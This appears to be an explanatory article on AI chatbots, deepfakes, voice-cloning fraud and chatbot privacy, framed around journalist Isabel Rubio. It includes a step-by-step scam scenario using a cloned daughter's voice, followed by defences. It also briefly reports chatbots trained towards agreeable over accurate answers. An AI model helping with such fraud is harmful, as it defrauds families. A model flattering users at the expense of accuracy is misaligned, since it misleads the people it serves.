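# Isabel Rubio's El País reporting on AI tools, deepfakes and chatbot risks

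## Isabel Rubio's work at El País and her guides to AI tools

Isabel Rubio is a technology journalist at the Spanish newspaper El País who explains artificial intelligence to general readers. A search found no guide to AI tools under her byline and no profile of her career, and El País's English-language technology page lists stories without their authors' names. Such guides may well exist, but the explanations of the technology that follow are general background, not her advice. RTVE, Spain's public broadcaster, has an author page titled *Isabel Rubio*, but that journalist may be a different person.

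Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from large collections of examples. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that uses a language model to answer in conversation. OpenAI's *Getting started* defines a prompt as the question or instruction that starts the conversation. A prompt is usually text, but it can also be an image, a recording or a file.

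The language model breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. During training, developers adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in each example. TechRadar's *How to use ChatGPT* compares the result to a very powerful autocorrect. This describes the basic loop fairly well but leaves out much of what chatbots do in late 2026, when many can also search the web and run code.

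The same loop explains how a chatbot can state falsehoods fluently. Suppose a user asks where a little-known painter was born. The training text may contain almost nothing about the painter, but it contains a vast number of sentences in which somebody "was born in" some town. The model can therefore write a well-formed sentence naming a plausible town, and the sentence reads just as smoothly if the town is wrong. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Tips for users to detect AI generated content* warns of these inventions, known as hallucinations, and of answers that lack up-to-date background. Web search helps more with outdated answers than with hallucinations, because a chatbot can still misreport a page it has found.

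OpenAI advises beginners to refine an answer by asking follow-up questions. This is a good way to get a clearer or more relevant reply, but a poor way to check a fact, because the second answer comes from the same model and may repeat the error. A museum's page or a biography would be a better place to check the painter's birthplace.

Errors can also come from a later stage of training, when developers use people's ratings to steer the model towards answers that users like. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one. In *La trampa de los chats de Inteligencia Artificial*, for the Spanish broadcaster Antena 3, Tomás (2026) reported that experts warn that a chatbot looks for the most satisfying answer, not the correct one. This is too strong as a general rule, because developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check and reward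 correct answers.

The warning comes from the experts Tomás quotes, and the same distinction between a journalist and her sources applies to Rubio's work. A quotation in a news report or explainer is evidence of what the interviewee thinks, but it doesn't show that the journalist agrees. Rubio's own claims are the ones she makes without attributing them to anyone, and a specialist's recommendation becomes hers only if she endorses it.

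A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. *La metamorfosis de la verdad* (2025), an article in the journal *Derecom*, traces the technique to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In one early method for swapping faces, a single network learns to compress pictures of two people into a compact description of pose, expression and lighting. Two more networks, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from the description. Compressing a frame of the first person and rebuilding it with the second person's network produces the second person's face with the first person's expression. Newer generators can work without this pairing, from a photograph and a written instruction.

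Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. In a common design, one network turns a sample of speech into numbers that capture the speaker's pitch, timbre and accent, and another uses those numbers to read out any text in a similar voice. Some systems need only a few seconds of speech, so a short clip from social media can be enough. Banco de España's *Deepfakes y fraudes basados en inteligencia artificial* (2026), a set of slides for the public, lists video and voice impersonation among the harmful uses of AI.

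## Her reporting on deepfakes, cloned voices and fraud

A search found no article by Rubio on deepfake victims, spotting fakes, voice cloning or fraud, so none of the advice below is hers. Other El País writers have covered sexual deepfakes, which put a real person into nude or sexual material without consent. Raúl Limón reported on AI-made sexual images on 18 September 2023, and *AI fueles a surge in online abuse against women in India* (Maqbool, 2026) covered the spread of such material on Indian social media.

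Spain's best-known case became public the same month as Limón's report. In Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura, minors used AI to turn schoolgirls' photographs into fake nudes and shared them. In 2024 a juvenile court sentenced 15 of the minors to a year's probation.

Advice on spotting fakes would have done little for those girls, because a classmate can know that a picture is fake and still share it. The girl in it mainly needs people to stop sharing it and platforms to take it down. Spain's data protection agency runs a priority channel where people can request the urgent removal of sexual images published without consent. Banco de España addresses people who might make the images, telling them in its slides not to use anyone's picture with AI without consent and to think about the legal consequences and the psychological damage.

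Fraud is different because the target has to believe the fake, at least until the money has gone. In July 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of the archbishop of Mérida-Badajoz to ask for donations, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Voice Deepfake Used to Scam Parishioners in Mérida-Badajoz* (2025). Other fraudsters imitate a relative. Liz Benz, a mother of six, heard a cloned voice and believed that her son was in danger, according to an AFP report, ABC Color's *20 minutos de pánico* (2026). The same report puts Americans' losses to AI scams in the previous year at more than $893 million, a figure that covers AI scams in general and not just those using cloned voices.

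A fraud of the second kind might run as follows, with an invented student, Marta, and her father as the target:

1. The criminal finds a video that Marta has posted in public and copies a few seconds of her speech.
2. He clones her voice. He can type the sentences in advance, or use a program that converts his own speech into her voice during the call.
3. He looks for her father's name and telephone number on social media or in leaked data. He may also falsify the caller ID so that Marta's number appears on the father's screen.
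4. The father hears Marta crying and saying that she has caused a car accident. A "lawyer" soon takes over the call. This keeps the cloned part short and gives Marta's voice fewer questions to answer.
5. The lawyer demands an immediate transfer to keep her out of jail, and tells the father to stay on the line and talk to nobody else.

Marta could make her account private, which might stop the fraud at the start. But this is weak protection, because friends post videos too and a fraudster may be able to use a voicemail greeting just as well.

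Her father could listen for flaws once the call begins. *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (EBA, 2026), a European Banking Authority guide, lists unnatural intonation, a lack of pauses and speech that is too fluent or robotic as warning signs. It also cautions that AI-generated speech can sound very natural. In *Cuando un desconocido tiene la voz de quien más quieres* (2026), Gómez García, a professor of signal theory at the University of Granada, writes that the ear cannot tell a cloned voice from the original. Even if some clones can be detected by ear, a frightened parent on a poor telephone line would struggle to do so.

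The father's best move is to hang up before paying and call Marta on the number he already has for her. This works however good the clone is. The criminal can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but that doesn't let him intercept calls to Marta's real number. If she answers from the library, her father will know the call was a fraud. If she doesn't answer, he should try her flatmate or her university, since a missed call doesn't show whether she is in trouble. Calling back can fail if the criminal has taken over Marta's phone line, but that requires a second, harder attack.

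A code word agreed on in person also lets a family verify a caller without judging the sound of the voice, but it has to stay secret and people have to remember it in a panic. A question about the family dog is less secure if the dog appears often in Marta's social media posts. Neither method would have helped the parishioners of Mérida-Badajoz, who presumably had no code word with their archbishop, but they could have called the archdiocese on its published number.

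The same division applies to images and video. Many familiar tips depend on visible flaws, such as misshapen hands or lips that don't match the words, and become less useful as developers remove those flaws. Hany Farid, a specialist in forensic image analysis, no longer trusts his own eyes, according to ElHuffPost's *El mayor experto del mundo en detectar falsificaciones* (2026). This is one expert's judgement, not a measured error rate, but an ordinary reader glancing at a phone would probably do no better. An obvious flaw is still a good reason for suspicion, but a lack of visible flaws doesn't show that a video is real.

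AI detectors, which estimate whether AI made a piece of material, can pick up statistical traces that people cannot see. The New York Times tested more than a dozen of them and found their results useful but not certain. The reliability of a detector's warnings also depends on how common fakes are in the material. If 20 of 1,000 videos are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos will flag 18 fakes and 49 real videos, so about 73% of its warnings will be false. That share would be much smaller if half the videos were fake.

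A negative result also calls for caution, because compression by a messaging app can erase the traces a detector relies on, and a new generator may leave traces that were absent from the detector's training data. Detectors are therefore reasonable for deciding which videos to examine more closely, but a negative result is not a good enough reason to send money.

Looking for the source of a video of a politician or celebrity serves the same purpose as calling Marta back. A reader can check whether the person's official account carries the video, find the earliest copy and see whether news organisations have independently confirmed the event. Ten sites that repost the same clip count as one source. If the video promotes an investment, the reader can look up the company in the financial regulator's register without using any link or telephone number in the advertisement. These checks take longer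 than looking at someone's hands and are sometimes inconclusive, but they work just as well when the fakes improve.

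## Her reporting on chatbot risks and AI regulation

A search found no article by Rubio on false answers, chatbot privacy, vulnerable users or AI regulation, including the EU's 2024 AI Act. None of the privacy advice below is hers.

The Isabel Rubio who writes for RTVE is the former El País journalist. In her RTVE profile, she writes that she worked for the newspaper for eight years, covering companies such as Apple, OpenAI and TikTok, and that she specialised in fact-checking at Maldita.es and Factchequeado. She may well have written about chatbots while covering OpenAI, but the profile doesn't show what she reported about their risks.

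Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, tells people in its guide *Cuidado con lo que le confías* not to give AI tools their full name, address, telephone number, identity number or picture, because these could leak onto the internet or turn up in search engines. It suggests describing a fictional case instead. For example, a nurse with epilepsy who wants to know whether night shifts are risky could ask about an invented hospital worker. She could change details such as her town, but would need to keep facts that affect the answer, such as her medication.

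The AEPD also warns that other information can identify people even if they give no personal data. For example, the nurse could be identified without her name if she mentions that she is the only one working nights at a clinic in a particular village.

A fictional case protects the nurse less from the company that runs the chatbot, because she has probably logged in with her own email address. The chatbot may also store what she tells it. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Los chatbots de IA están desarrollando tu “autorretrato algorítmico”*, an article for Gizmodo, that ChatGPT can keep information from one conversation and use it to personalise later answers without the user noticing. In a simple design, the program saves a short note, such as "has epilepsy and works nights", and adds it to the prompt the next time she writes. The language model itself doesn't change, but if she asks for holiday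 ideas a month later, the answer might take her epilepsy into account.

Yildirim reports that researchers at two Max Planck institutes and other institutions analysed people's ChatGPT conversation histories and called the resulting profile an "algorithmic self-portrait". The name fits because users supply the material themselves, often without realising how much they reveal. The nurse might mention her shifts in March, her village in May and her daughter's school in June. A stranger couldn't identify her from any one of these details, but might from all three. Advice about what to leave out of a single conversation doesn't address this risk very well. The study concerns ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much other chatbots remember.

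Memory is also useful, and the nurse may be glad not to explain her condition every time. If she would rather not use it, she can turn it off in ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT will then stop using saved notes in later answers, but the company may still keep a record of her conversations.

Del Castillo (2026) reports in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* that Spanish researchers found that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI tools also pass data from chats to advertisers. The data included conversation titles, uploaded documents and screenshots of chats, though not necessarily all of these from every tool. Chatbots commonly generate the title from the user's first message, so a title alone can reveal a lot, such as "Epilepsy and night shifts" for the nurse's conversation.

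The data went to tracking networks used for personalised advertising. A typical tracker is code on a web page that reports a visit to an outside company, along with an identifier that lets the company recognise the same browser on other sites. The company could connect an interest in epilepsy with the browser the nurse uses for shopping, even if it never learned her name. A study of this kind can show that data left the chatbot's site, but not what the recipients did with it. Del Castillo reports that European privacy authorities were already examining the findings in September 2026.

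Turning off memory would not stop these trackers. The nurse could refuse advertising cookies or use a browser that blocks trackers, which should reduce the data they receive, but she couldn't easily tell whether they were still receiving any. If she wants help understanding a medical report, copying out the paragraph that puzzles her, without her name or the clinic's, would be safer than uploading the whole document.
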